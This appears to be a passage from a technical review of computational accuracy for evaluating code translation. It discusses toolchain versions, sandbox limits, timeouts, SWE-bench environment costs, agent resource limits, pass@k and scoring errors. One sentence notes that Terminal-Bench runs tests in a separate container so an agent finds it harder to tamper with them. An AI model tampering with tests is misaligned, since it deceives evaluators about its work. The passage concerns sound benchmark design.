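Language models are likely to write code of this kind because they learn from programs written over many years. TransCoder's faulty averaging function may be an example. In Python 2, "/" rounded down when dividing two integers, so the function would match the reference on every pair of integers.

This variety is probably why ExecEval supports 44 compiler and interpreter versions for only 11 languages. Khan and colleagues built it for a collection of programs from the contest site Codeforces, written for problems that date from 2010 to 2022. Each program is labeled with the compiler or interpreter it was written for. ExecEval includes five versions of Java, from 6 to 17, and both Python 2 and Python 3, so it can run an old program under the language rules its author expected.

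Khan and colleagues chose one toolchain per language for code written by models, but some of their labels leave out the compiler version. The C++ label, "GNU C++17", names the language standard but not the version of GCC. The Go label is just "Go", although the list of supported versions identifies it as Go 1.19.

### What a report needs to state

Some programming contests publish their build settings, since contestants want to know how the judges will build their code. AtCoder (2025), a Japanese contest site, publishes a short file for each language. The file for one C++ setup gives the compiler version (GCC 14.2.0), the command that installs it, the complete build command, and the command that runs the program. The build command sets the language standard (`-std=gnu++20`) and the optimisation level (`-O2`), and `-static` copies the libraries into the program so that it doesn't have to find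 them when it starts. Another contest, ICPC Japan, gives a similar command for C on its *Compiler Options* page. That command ends with `-lm`, so contestants can use `sqrt` without a linker error.

AtCoder's build command also contains the flag `-DEVAL`, which defines the name `EVAL`. A program can include or leave out parts of its code depending on whether that name is defined. Whether a program compiles can depend on such names. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified bug from BusyBox, a collection of small Unix tools. One part of the code defines a data type if two options are both on, and another part uses that type whenever the second option is on. The program compiles under three of the four possible settings and fails when only the second option is on. A harness that builds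 the code once would test only one of the four.

For a CA score to be reproducible, a report therefore needs to state at least the following:

| Detail | How it can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Full compiler or interpreter version | GCC 14 rejects C code that GCC 13 accepts |
| Language standard | A type called `bool` is allowed in C17 but not in C23 |
| Complete build command, in order | `-lm` may have no effect if it comes before the source file |
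| Installed libraries and their versions | A candidate that uses GMP can't build without it |
| Operating system and processor | The size of `long` differs between systems |
| Any clean-up of the model's output | Removing explanatory text can turn a failure into a pass |

A paper can report most of its compiler setup in one sentence, as Gheyi and colleagues do when they give the exact build of Clang, the version of macOS and the flag `-std=c99`.

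### Whether containers solve the problem

An evaluator can also publish the environment as a container image, a file that holds the toolchain, the libraries and the harness. ExecEval comes in this form. Anyone who runs the image gets the same compiler and flags, which covers most of the items in the table, including details the written report leaves out.

The image has to be the original, though, because rebuilding it from its instructions can give a different result. AtCoder's install command asks for `g++-14`, which could install 14.2 or a later release in the same series. According to GCC's guide, version 14.3 changed how the standard C++ list type handles some kinds of input, which can stop certain programs from compiling.

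Containers also reproduce any mistakes in their setup. If the build command inside an image lacks `-lm`, the same correct programs will fail in every copy. Similarly, when a program has undefined behaviour, using the same compiler makes the result more repeatable without making it more meaningful.

Finally, a container doesn't include a processor, so results can still differ between machines. On a GCC mailing list, a developer reported small differences in decimal results after building an application for arm64, the type of processor in most phones and many newer laptops and servers. The cause was the combined multiply-and-add instruction, which GCC uses by default on arm64 but not in standard builds for 64-bit PC processors. The developer had to add `-ffp-contract=off` and rebuild the whole application. An evaluator who publishes an image for each of these processor types would need the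 same flag in both.

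## Time, memory and the cost of running the tests

Ren and colleagues also objected that CA depends on the available computing resources. A machine has to run every candidate on every input, and nobody knows in advance how long a candidate will take or how much memory it will need. Evaluators therefore set time and memory limits, and a correct candidate that exceeds either fails. The runs also use machine time and storage, only a little for short functions but much more for tasks from real software projects.

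### How a sandbox enforces limits

Some generated programs never finish. For example, a Python loop that should count down to zero runs forever if the model wrote a plus sign instead of a minus. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, so the test harness has to stop any program that exceeds a fixed time limit. A faulty program can also use up the machine's memory, fill its disk or delete its files.

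The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can use and reach. ExecEval, the service that Khan and colleagues built to run programs in 11 languages, relies on standard Linux features for this. Its default limits include:

| Resource | Default limit | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 2 seconds | Endless loops |
| Memory the program can reserve | 2 GB | Using up the machine's memory |
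| Processes | 1 | Starting many copies of the program |
| Size of any file the program writes | 0 | Filling the disk |
| Open files | 4 | Opening files without end |

Khan and colleagues tested ExecEval's process limit with a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can do nothing else. ExecEval allowed it only one process, so it looped without making copies until its time ran out. ExecEval also blocks network connections by default and runs candidates under user accounts that have no access to sensitive files.

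Some of these limits have to suit the language. Java's runtime starts several threads, and Linux counts them towards the process limit, so a limit of one would stop every Java program. Khan and colleagues therefore adjust the limits on processes and open files for each language. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) has a separate list of permitted system calls (requests to the operating system) for each language. *Klear-CodeTest* reports a higher success rate with this sandbox than with Firejail, a common general-purpose sandbox, so the choice of sandbox can also affect verdicts.

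ExecEval's two-second limit counts processor time rather than elapsed time. A candidate that waits for input that never arrives uses almost no processor time, so a harness also needs a limit on elapsed time. But a program takes longer to finish when many others share the processor, so a correct candidate might exceed that second limit only because the machine is busy.

### When limits reject correct code

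Unlike a wrong output, a timeout doesn't prove that a candidate is wrong, because the candidate may just have needed more time.

Benchmarks often set a time limit to suit the source program, which may be highly optimised C++, and then apply it to translations into slower languages. Suppose a C++ program takes 0.2 seconds and the limit is 2 seconds. A Python translation that follows the same steps but runs 50 times slower takes 10 seconds and fails. Rabbi and colleagues found correct translations that failed this way in their study of false failures. Java is much faster than Python once running, but its virtual machine takes time to start, which can matter when the limit is tight.

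Rabbi and colleagues suggest scaling the time limit to the target language, but they don't propose a factor or report how many translations failed for this reason. ExecEval already had a setting for this in 2023, `timelimit_factor`. Its value for JavaScript is 3, which presumably triples the limit. A fixed factor is only a rough correction, because the Python translation in the example would still fail if the limit were tripled to 6 seconds.

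A more precise method is to time known correct solutions. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, a benchmark of contest problems in five languages, set the limit for each problem and language from human-written solutions:

$$\text{limit} = 3 \times \max_{r,\,t}\ \text{time}(r, t)$$

*r* is a reference solution in the target language and *t* is a test, so the limit is three times the longest that any reference solution took on any test. If the slowest Python reference solution took 12 seconds, a Python candidate would get 36 seconds. The evaluator has to measure these times on the machine that will run the candidates. Nogueira and colleagues kept the limits loose because evaluators may not fully control their hardware. CA tests that include a reference function in the target language could use the same method, although a single reference gives less information about how much running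 times vary among correct solutions.

Other evaluators set one time limit long enough for any language. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) allows 180 seconds for a candidate's full set of tests in C++, Java, Rust, Python or Go. The command that runs the Go tests also compiles the code, so the limit for Go probably includes compilation.

When TransCoder translated Java to Python, 17.7% of the functions timed out, compared with 0.9% from C++ to Python. For translations into Java, the rate was 15.0% from Python and 2.1% from C++. Translations into the same language were run on the same tests, so a slow language can't explain these gaps. Most of the extra timeouts probably came from endless loops or other mistakes in the translated code.

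More direct evidence comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write solutions to contest problems. The researchers reran programs that had exceeded a time or memory limit, allowing 100 times as much time, and between 16% and 40% passed all the tests. A language model judged whether the programs that still exceeded a limit were correct, and the researchers reviewed cases where its repeated judgements disagreed. In total, they found wrong code in 5% to 32% of the original failures. The rerun programs had already passed the tests with smaller inputs, so they were probably correct more often than programs that time out in general.

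Computational accuracy is only supposed to measure whether the outputs match, so failing a correct but slow program is harder to justify than in a programming contest, where speed is part of the task. An evaluator can at least report timeouts separately, as the TransCoder team did, or rerun the programs that timed out with a longer limit.

Longer time limits slow testing down because an endless loop always runs until the limit. At a timeout rate of 17.7%, about 124 of the roughly 700 translations from Java to Python timed out. At ten seconds each, they would take about 20 minutes on one processor. With a limit 100 times as long, they could take up to 34 hours.

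Whether a slow candidate fails also depends on input size. Zheng and colleagues trained several copies of a model, rewarding some for passing only the tests with small inputs and others for passing larger ones too. On the full set of tests, the copies trained on small inputs exceeded the limits more often. But the copies trained on larger inputs gave more wrong answers on hard problems, so both groups solved almost the same share of those problems.

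Memory limits can cause similar problems. Rabbi and colleagues found C translations that reserved more than 16 GB for global arrays, a pattern the models had copied from source programs with very large global data structures. All three models did this, but in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers consider it a problem with the models' output rather than with the evaluation.

The verdict on a program can depend on how the harness measures memory. Linux usually assigns physical memory only when a program writes to it, so a program may reserve 16 GB but use very little. That program might pass a limit on memory in use but would fail ExecEval's default limit, which counts all reserved memory.

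### What it costs to test functions

The machine time for a set of tests is roughly

$$\text{machine time} = P \times S \times L \times T \times s$$

where *P* is the number of problems, *S* the number of samples (separate attempts) per problem, *L* the number of languages, *T* the number of tests per problem and *s* the seconds per test.

In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 solutions to each of 106 contest problems in each of 11 languages, making 23,320 programs. At about 50 tests per problem, that is nearly 1.2 million test runs. They took about 2 hours and 12 minutes on 61 workers (processes that run candidates in parallel). This gives a rough estimate of *s*, around 0.4 seconds of worker time per test, including the time to build the programs.

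By default, ExecEval stops testing a candidate after its first failed test, which cut the total to about 12 minutes. This doesn't change CA, because a single failure makes the verdict 0. Stopping early saves time only on wrong candidates, and it helped here because GPT-3.5 failed most of these problems. If 90% of the programs had been correct and every test had taken equally long, it would have saved at most 10% of the time. An evaluator that stops early also can't report the share of tests a wrong candidate passed, which PROBE does report.

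TransCoder's test set is much smaller, with about 700 functions per language and ten inputs each. Counting each of the six translation directions as a language and assuming 0.4 seconds per test, one translation per function would take

$$700 \times 1 \times 6 \times 10 \times 0.4\ \text{s} = 16{,}800\ \text{s}$$

or about 4 hours and 40 minutes on one processor core. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, the whole evaluation costs about 25 cents. The true figure is probably lower, because TransCoder's scripts run all ten inputs in one program and so start it only once.

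Running 299 random inputs per function instead of ten would catch most mistakes that affect 1 in 100 inputs, and would raise the estimate to about 140 core-hours, or $7. The computing required is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid CA for short functions, unless the evaluator needs a very large number of samples, as in training.

### Tasks that need their own environment

Testing a change to a real software project takes more computing resources. Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from 12 Python projects, needs the project's code as it was just before the developers fixed the issue, and compatible versions of its libraries. Evaluators usually store the code and libraries for each task together as a container image.

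Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, tested several models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each run took 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory. The shortest run works out at about 4 core-minutes per task, so with one attempt in one language the product is

$$500 \times 1 \times 1 \times 4\ \text{core-minutes} \approx 33\ \text{core-hours}$$

The 4 core-minutes replace *T* × *s* in the formula, so ten attempts per task would take about 330 core-hours. The 4 core-minutes include the time the model spent writing its solution, but they are still far more than the 4 seconds it takes to run ten tests on a function at 0.4 seconds each.

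The machine is still unlikely to be the main expense. Each of these runs also used 100 to 150 million tokens of model input and output, which would cost $10 to $15 even at ten cents per million tokens. At the price assumed above, 33 core-hours would cost less than $2.

Those times don't include building the environments. According to Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to running the benchmark with a UK government test suite, building all the environment images takes up to several hours and about 280 GB of storage. For the full benchmark, SWE-bench's own documentation describes a choice between keeping every image, which is fastest but takes about 2,000 GB, and keeping only the parts that tasks share, which is slower but takes about 100 GB.

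Epoch AI calculated that the full set of images takes up 684 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). Each image consists of layers that record changes to the files, and a machine needs only one copy of a layer that several images share. Adding up the sizes of all the images gives too high a total because it counts shared layers more than once.

Moving more files into shared layers saves further space. The image for one task from Django, a web framework, had a 330 MB layer of its own, mostly the project's complete history. Epoch AI moved the history into a layer that many Django tasks share, leaving 40 MB for the individual task. Django accounts for 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, so if they were all like this one, the change would save almost 250 GB. Together with similar changes, it reduced the full set to 67 GiB:

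| Collection | Environments | Storage | Average per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, original images | 500 | 189 GiB | 0.38 GiB |
| SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's images | 500 | 30 GiB | 0.06 GiB |
| Full SWE-bench, original images | 2,290 | 684 GiB | 0.30 GiB |
| Full SWE-bench, Epoch AI's images | 2,290 | 67 GiB | 0.03 GiB |

These averages are low because the tasks come from only 12 projects. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) compares several tools that build environments automatically, using 200 repositories. Average image size ranged from about 1.0 to 4.1 GB across the tools. The tool that built the most working images averaged 3.3 GB, partly because it installed a compiler for 139 of the repositories and rarely deleted leftover installation files.

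Training a model on such tasks requires far more environments than testing one. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train coding agents. In one week, its container service handled 102,171 task environments. These were built on 11,266 base images and took up 82.8 TB.

Building and starting environments also takes time and can fail. Epoch AI couldn't build four of the 2,294 SWE-bench images. Early builds for *daVinci-Env* (2026), a large collection of such environments, often timed out while downloading Python and its libraries, until its developers prepared base images for each Python version in advance. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), preparing an environment without a container took an average of 23.62 seconds, about a quarter of the time it took with one. With containers, preparing environments for 500 tasks one after another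 would take about 13 hours.

These requirements support the resource objection better than those of testing functions do. But once someone has published the images, other evaluators can download them, so they don't have to repeat most of the work for every model.

### When an agent works under the limits

A CA test begins with a finished function, so time and memory limits can determine whether the function completes its run, but they can't change its code. An agent is a language model that runs commands, sees the results and decides what to do next. If it works under those limits, they can also affect the code it writes.

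Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports an experiment on this effect using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

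| | Strict limits | Three times the recommended resources | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Change in success rate from strict limits | – | About +2 points | +6 points |

The gain of about 2 points at three times the recommended resources could be due to chance (*p* = 0.40), although infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points. Most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

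Between three times the recommended resources and no cap, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can therefore explain less than half of that gain. The rest came from agents succeeding with methods that needed more resources, such as installing large libraries or running memory-intensive tests.

One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models started by installing several large Python libraries, and under tight memory limits the container ran out of memory during installation, before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the calculations using only Python's standard library, which needed much less memory. The memory limit therefore affected which approach succeeded, as well as how reliably the benchmark ran.

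The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory. The company saw the same pattern on Terminal-Bench with several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Strict enforcement caused crashes partly because of how containers handle memory. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit at which the system stops it. Anthropic had originally set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief peak above it ended the attempt. Anthropic suggests publishing both values for each task, with enough room between them to prevent such crashes but not enough to change the score noticeably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount achieved both. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than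 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

The false timeouts show that the environment can affect scores when a harness has to run a model's finished code, so Anthropic's claim that it doesn't affect benchmarks of finished output isn't quite true. But a finished function is much easier to check than an agent, because an evaluator can run the same code again with more time, as Zheng and colleagues did. To test an agent fairly under new limits, the evaluator has to have it attempt the whole task again.

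### Deciding what to run again

Repeating an agent's work can take a lot of computation. A single evaluation of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 2026 version with 66 tasks, used 21.6 billion tokens. The benchmark's developers therefore want to repeat attempts only when a change makes it necessary.

Some tasks in earlier versions of Terminal-Bench had resource limits too tight for valid solutions. The *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page from Snorkel AI, a company that contributes to the benchmark, lists this among the reasons for fixing 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) reports that agents failed some tasks in version 3.0 because the limits were too low for the work.

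For version 4.0, the developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours. The strongest models rarely or never reached it, though Sonnet 5 sometimes did. The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because the latest models always solved them.

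Each version number now has three parts, which show whether existing results remain valid:

| Part that changes | What evaluators have to do | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | Rerun: agents attempt the tasks again | New tasks, different prompts, new time or memory limits for the agent |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Regrade: the tests judge the saved work again | Correcting a test that was too strict |
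| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Reuse: existing scores remain valid | Updating documentation, fixing the version of a library |

Since Terminal-Bench 3.0, the agent has worked in one container and the tests have run in another. The harness saves the agent's files and copies them to the second container, so evaluators can regrade them later. Separating the containers also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests. Snorkel AI already lists a version 4.1, which by these rules should have required only regrading.

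The same labels would work for CA, though changing the time limit only requires regrading the translated functions, whereas an agent has to be rerun. If evaluators publish the functions a model wrote, anyone can retest them with a longer limit, a corrected reference or more inputs, without paying to run the model again.

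## From single verdicts to a score

A harness produces one verdict per candidate, and an evaluator has to turn several hundred of these into a score. Researchers count in different ways, and the choice of method can change a single model's score by more than 30 percentage points. Chance and faulty tests also affect the score.

### Partial credit

Two scores are more lenient than CA's all-or-nothing rule: the share of individual test inputs passed and the share of candidates that compile. He and colleagues reported all three for their translation model, ExeCoder, and for GPT-4o, averaged over six translation directions:

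| Score | What it counts | ExeCoder | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation accuracy | Candidates that compile | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Case computational accuracy | Test inputs passed | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| Test computational accuracy | Candidates that pass all ten inputs | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Only the last row is CA as Lachaux and colleagues defined it. Confusingly, He and colleagues abbreviate *compilation* accuracy as "CA", so a reader could easily take ExeCoder's computational accuracy to be 92.7% instead of 83.0%. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by calling the share that compiles the "compilation success rate". Kowalczuk and colleagues use "success rate" for CA itself.

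The three rows also show how wrong the failed translations were. About 9.6% of ExeCoder's translations compiled but failed at least one input. If the translations that didn't compile passed nothing, those that compiled but failed passed about half of their inputs on average. Partial credit counts such a function as half a success, although a program that relied on it would often get wrong answers.

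The gap can be much larger for changes to real software. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code attempt five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved one task. Five tasks are too few to estimate a rate, and some of the hidden tests may have checked features that worked before the patch.

Partial credit is most useful when almost no programs pass every test. APPS, a 2021 set of programming problems, reported the share of tests passed because very few programs passed them all. The share of programs that compile is a weaker guide. Fan and colleagues found that translations of whole classes often compiled, but their computational accuracy was much lower than the share that compiled.

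### Counting the best of several attempts

A model can write more than one translation of a function. With greedy decoding, it adds the most probable next token at each step and produces a single translation. Beam search keeps the *N* most probable partial translations at each step and produces *N* candidates.

Lachaux and colleagues scored these candidates in two ways. "Beam N" counts a function as solved if any of the *N* candidates passes the tests. "Beam N - Top 1" tests only the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability. They compared TransCoder with two translators built on hand-written rules, j2py for Java to Python and a commercial product for C++ to Java:

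| | Java to Python | C++ to Java |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based translator | 38.3% | 61.0% |
| TransCoder, greedy decoding | 35.0% | 60.9% |
| TransCoder, Beam 10 - Top 1 | 49.0% | 65.1% |
| TransCoder, Beam 10 | 64.4% | 73.4% |
| TransCoder, Beam 25 | 68.7% | 74.8% |

For the averaging function, greedy decoding produced the faulty version with "/", while beam search also found the correct version with "//". Beam N counts the function as solved because one of the candidates passes the tests, even if the model ranks the faulty version higher.

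Lachaux and colleagues used the Beam 25 scores to conclude that TransCoder outperformed both rule-based translators by a wide margin. But those translators each produced one translation per function, while TransCoder produced 25, and the same tests were used to select the best one and to grade it. Someone with 25 candidates and no tests wouldn't know which to use. When each system submits one translation chosen without the tests, TransCoder does slightly worse than both translators with greedy decoding and better than both with Beam 10 - Top 1.

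Extra attempts also give wrong code more chances to pass. If all 25 candidates for a function were wrong and each had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one would pass 40% of the time. Beam candidates often differ by only a few tokens, so their chances are not independent and the real figure would be lower.

Beam N is more realistic if the user has other tests for choosing among the translations. Lachaux and colleagues suggested creating them from the source function. BabelCoder, by Rabbi and colleagues, repairs its translations with such tests, and the benchmark's own tests are used only in the final evaluation.

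*INTERTRANS* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) did use the benchmark's tests to choose a translation. Its system translates through other languages, for example from Python to Rust to Java, and makes up to 85 attempts until one passes. Its best averages, 93.8% on TransCoder's functions and 95.4% on HumanEval-X, are therefore closer to Beam N than to ordinary CA.

To make the comparison fairer, Macedo and colleagues also gave direct translation ten attempts. This raised its scores by only one percentage point each, from 72.2% to 73.2% and from 65.9% to 66.9%. The ten attempts were probably almost identical, which would make them a weaker baseline than ten distinct attempts.

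### The pass@k estimator

The standard way to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples passes, comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. The evaluator generates *n* samples for a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the number *c* that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

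The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong. The evaluator then averages the result over all problems.

Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five samples from the ten, and 21 ways to pick five from the seven that fail. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. For *k* = 1, the formula gives 3/10, the share of samples that pass.

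It might seem simpler to estimate the success rate as *c*/*n* and calculate 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, but this gives an answer that is too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator draws two samples:

| Samples that pass | Probability | Simple method | Chen and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
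| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

Pass@k has the same limitation as Beam N. On HumanEval, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% if the evaluator used the tests to choose the best one, but 44.5% if the evaluator chose the one with the highest average token log-probability. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an "oracle" that knows the tests in advance.

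The formula also requires *n* to be the number of independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the number of tests instead. This mistake gives a pass@5 of 97.6% to a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests and 100% to one that passes 2 of 5, although both programs are wrong and should score zero.

Ordinary CA corresponds to pass@1, and some papers write it as CA@1. Kowalczuk and colleagues consider it less computationally demanding than pass@k because it needs only one translation per function.

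### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the functions a model might have to translate, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If the *N* functions are independent draws, the standard error of CA, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{CA}\,(1-\text{CA})}{N}}$$

TransCoder scored 60.9% on 481 functions translated from C++ to Java, so the standard error is √(0.609 × 0.391 / 481), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56.5% to 65.3%. The commercial translator scored 61.0%, a difference of less than one function, so these scores can't show which system is better.

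The errors in both scores add to the uncertainty in the gap between two systems. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points here. By that measure, TransCoder's 10.7-point lead over j2py with Beam 10 - Top 1 is clearly more than chance, but its 4.1-point lead over the commercial translator could be chance. With greedy decoding, TransCoder trails j2py by 3.3 points, which could also be chance.

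These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but both systems translated the same functions. A function-by-function comparison is usually more precise because only functions on which the verdicts differ affect the gap. If two equally good systems had different verdicts on 20 of 481 functions, the standard error of the gap would be about (√20)/481, or 0.9 points. This calculation requires the individual verdicts, which is a good reason to publish them.

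Many test sets are smaller than TransCoder's. A score of 90% on the 164 problems in EvalPlus has a standard error of 2.3 points. Rabbi and colleagues compared BabelCoder with INTERTRANS on only 31 programs, and both scored about 87%. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so one system could still be considerably better than the other.

### Variation between runs

A model can also write different code each time it runs, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. A parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable token.

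In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, making 60,000 runs in all. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With one scaffold, for example, the model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4%.

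Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the hardware and software can still change which token is most probable. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but it then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The run that searched a single file put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

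Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation *σ*, detecting a true improvement of *δ* requires roughly

$$m \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each system. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For the median standard deviation in the experiment, 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement, the same numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues report.

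They also recommend reporting pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, but its pass^5 was only 15.5%, which means many of its successes depended on luck.

Function translation scores seem to vary less between runs. Rabbi and colleagues ran BabelCoder five times on EvalPlus, and its scores ranged from 89.6% to 91.5%. But all five runs used the same 164 problems, so repeated runs don't reduce the 2.3-point standard error from the choice of problems.

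### How wrong verdicts change the score

Larger test sets and repeated runs don't correct a harness that gives wrong verdicts. Let *A* be the true share of correct candidates, *f* the share of correct candidates that the test rejects, and *g* the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The candidates that pass are the correct ones that the test doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones that it accepts:

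$$\text{observed CA} = A(1-f) + (1-A)\,g$$

Suppose *f* is 5% and *g* is 10%. These rates are plausible. Tang and colleagues' repairs to the TransCoder tests imply an even higher *f* for GPT-3.5, and about 8% of the incorrect contest solutions that Chambon and colleagues checked had passed the original tests. The result depends on how good the model is:

| True accuracy | Observed CA | Share of failures that are false |
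|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 18% |
| 95% | 90.75% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.15% | 85% |

At a true accuracy of 95%, the test wrongly rejects 4.75% of all candidates and correctly rejects 4.5%, so more than half of the apparent mistakes come from the harness. The same harness had little effect for a model that was right half the time, because nearly all of that model's failures were real.

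A perfect model would score only 95% in this example. Improvements also look smaller than they are, because the observed score rises by 1 − *f* − *g*, or 0.85 points, for each point of true accuracy. An improvement in true accuracy from 95% to 97% would appear as a gain of 1.7 points.

Another system could gain as much without being more accurate, because the false-failure rate depends partly on how a model writes its code, for instance whether it returns 1 or `true`. If a second system has the same true accuracy of 95%, but its coding style lowers *f* from 5% to 3%, its observed score is 92.65%, or 1.9 points higher. Small differences between strong systems may therefore reflect how well their code suits the tests.

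An evaluator who knew *f* and *g* could solve the formula for *A*. Estimating them requires checking a sample of both passes and failures by hand for each system, because the rates for one model may not apply to another.

### How close current systems are to the ceiling

Several recent systems score in the range where these errors matter:

| System | Test set | CA |
|---|---|---|
| ExeCoder (2025) | TransCoder functions, version by He and colleagues | 83.0% |
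| BootTrans, 7-billion-parameter version (2026) | TransCoder functions | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tested in 2026 | TransCoder functions, cleaned version | 89.8% |
| UniTrans, tested in 2026 | Functions in five languages | 94.4% |
| BabelCoder (2026) | Average of 29 combinations of test set and language pair | 94.2% |
| BabelCoder (2026) | CodeNet programs, Python to C++ | 99.5% |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced BootTrans in *Bootstrapping Code Translation with Weighted Multilanguage Exploration*. It trains existing language models by rewarding translations that compile and pass all their tests. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised CA on HumanEval-X from 68.5% to 83.8%, but on TransCoder's functions only from 88.2% to 89.2%. A related 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on those functions without the extra training. TransCoder's test set therefore seems to leave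 little room to show improvement, perhaps because many of the remaining failures are false.

Some of Wu and colleagues' other results are hard to explain by ability alone. On TransCoder's functions, Qwen3-32B scored 68.7%, while Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a nineteenth as many parameters, scored 79.6%. The larger model seems unlikely to be so much worse at translating short functions. The harness may have mishandled the format of its answers, but confirming this would require inspecting the failures.

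BabelCoder's 99.5% means that 199 of 200 programs passed, so at most one verdict can be a false failure. But the score doesn't limit the number of false passes, and CodeNet has only one test per program. On tests that BabelCoder generated from the source programs, CA for the same language pair was 97.0%.

The difference was larger for translation from Java to Go, where BabelCoder scored 87.5% on CodeNet's tests and 77.0% on the generated ones. Rabbi and colleagues think the generated tests are more demanding, which would mean fewer false passes. Some of the generated inputs could also be invalid, which would mean more false failures. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two scores alone. The gap between them is larger than most of the gaps between systems in the table.

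## Scoring code without running it

Ren and colleagues proposed CodeBLEU in 2020 because they wanted a score that doesn't require running code. They objected that computational accuracy depends on the programming language, the compiler and the available computing resources, but they didn't measure how much these factors affect the score. Other researchers have since trained models to predict test results, asked language models to judge code, and used logic to prove that two functions are equivalent.

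### Code that can't run on its own

The objection is most convincing for code that depends on other code. This invented Java method adds up the prices in a shopping basket:

```
double totalPrice() {
    double sum = 0;
    for (Item item : items)
        sum += item.price() * taxRate;
    return sum;
}
```

The method reads `items` and `taxRate` from the object it belongs to and calls `price`, which another class defines. A harness can't run it without both classes and a basket of suitable items. Lachaux and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only standalone functions, but that leaves out most Java code, since only 15% of the Java functions in TransCoder's training data were standalone.

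Ren and colleagues evaluated CodeBLEU partly on code that is hard or impossible to run. In one task, a model writes a Java method from a description and a list of the other variables and methods in its class. The list gives names and types but not the code inside the methods, so a generated method that calls one of them can't run. In another task, a model translates Java methods from Lucene, a search library, and three other open-source projects into C#. An evaluator could run those translations, but only after building each project and finding tests that reach each method.

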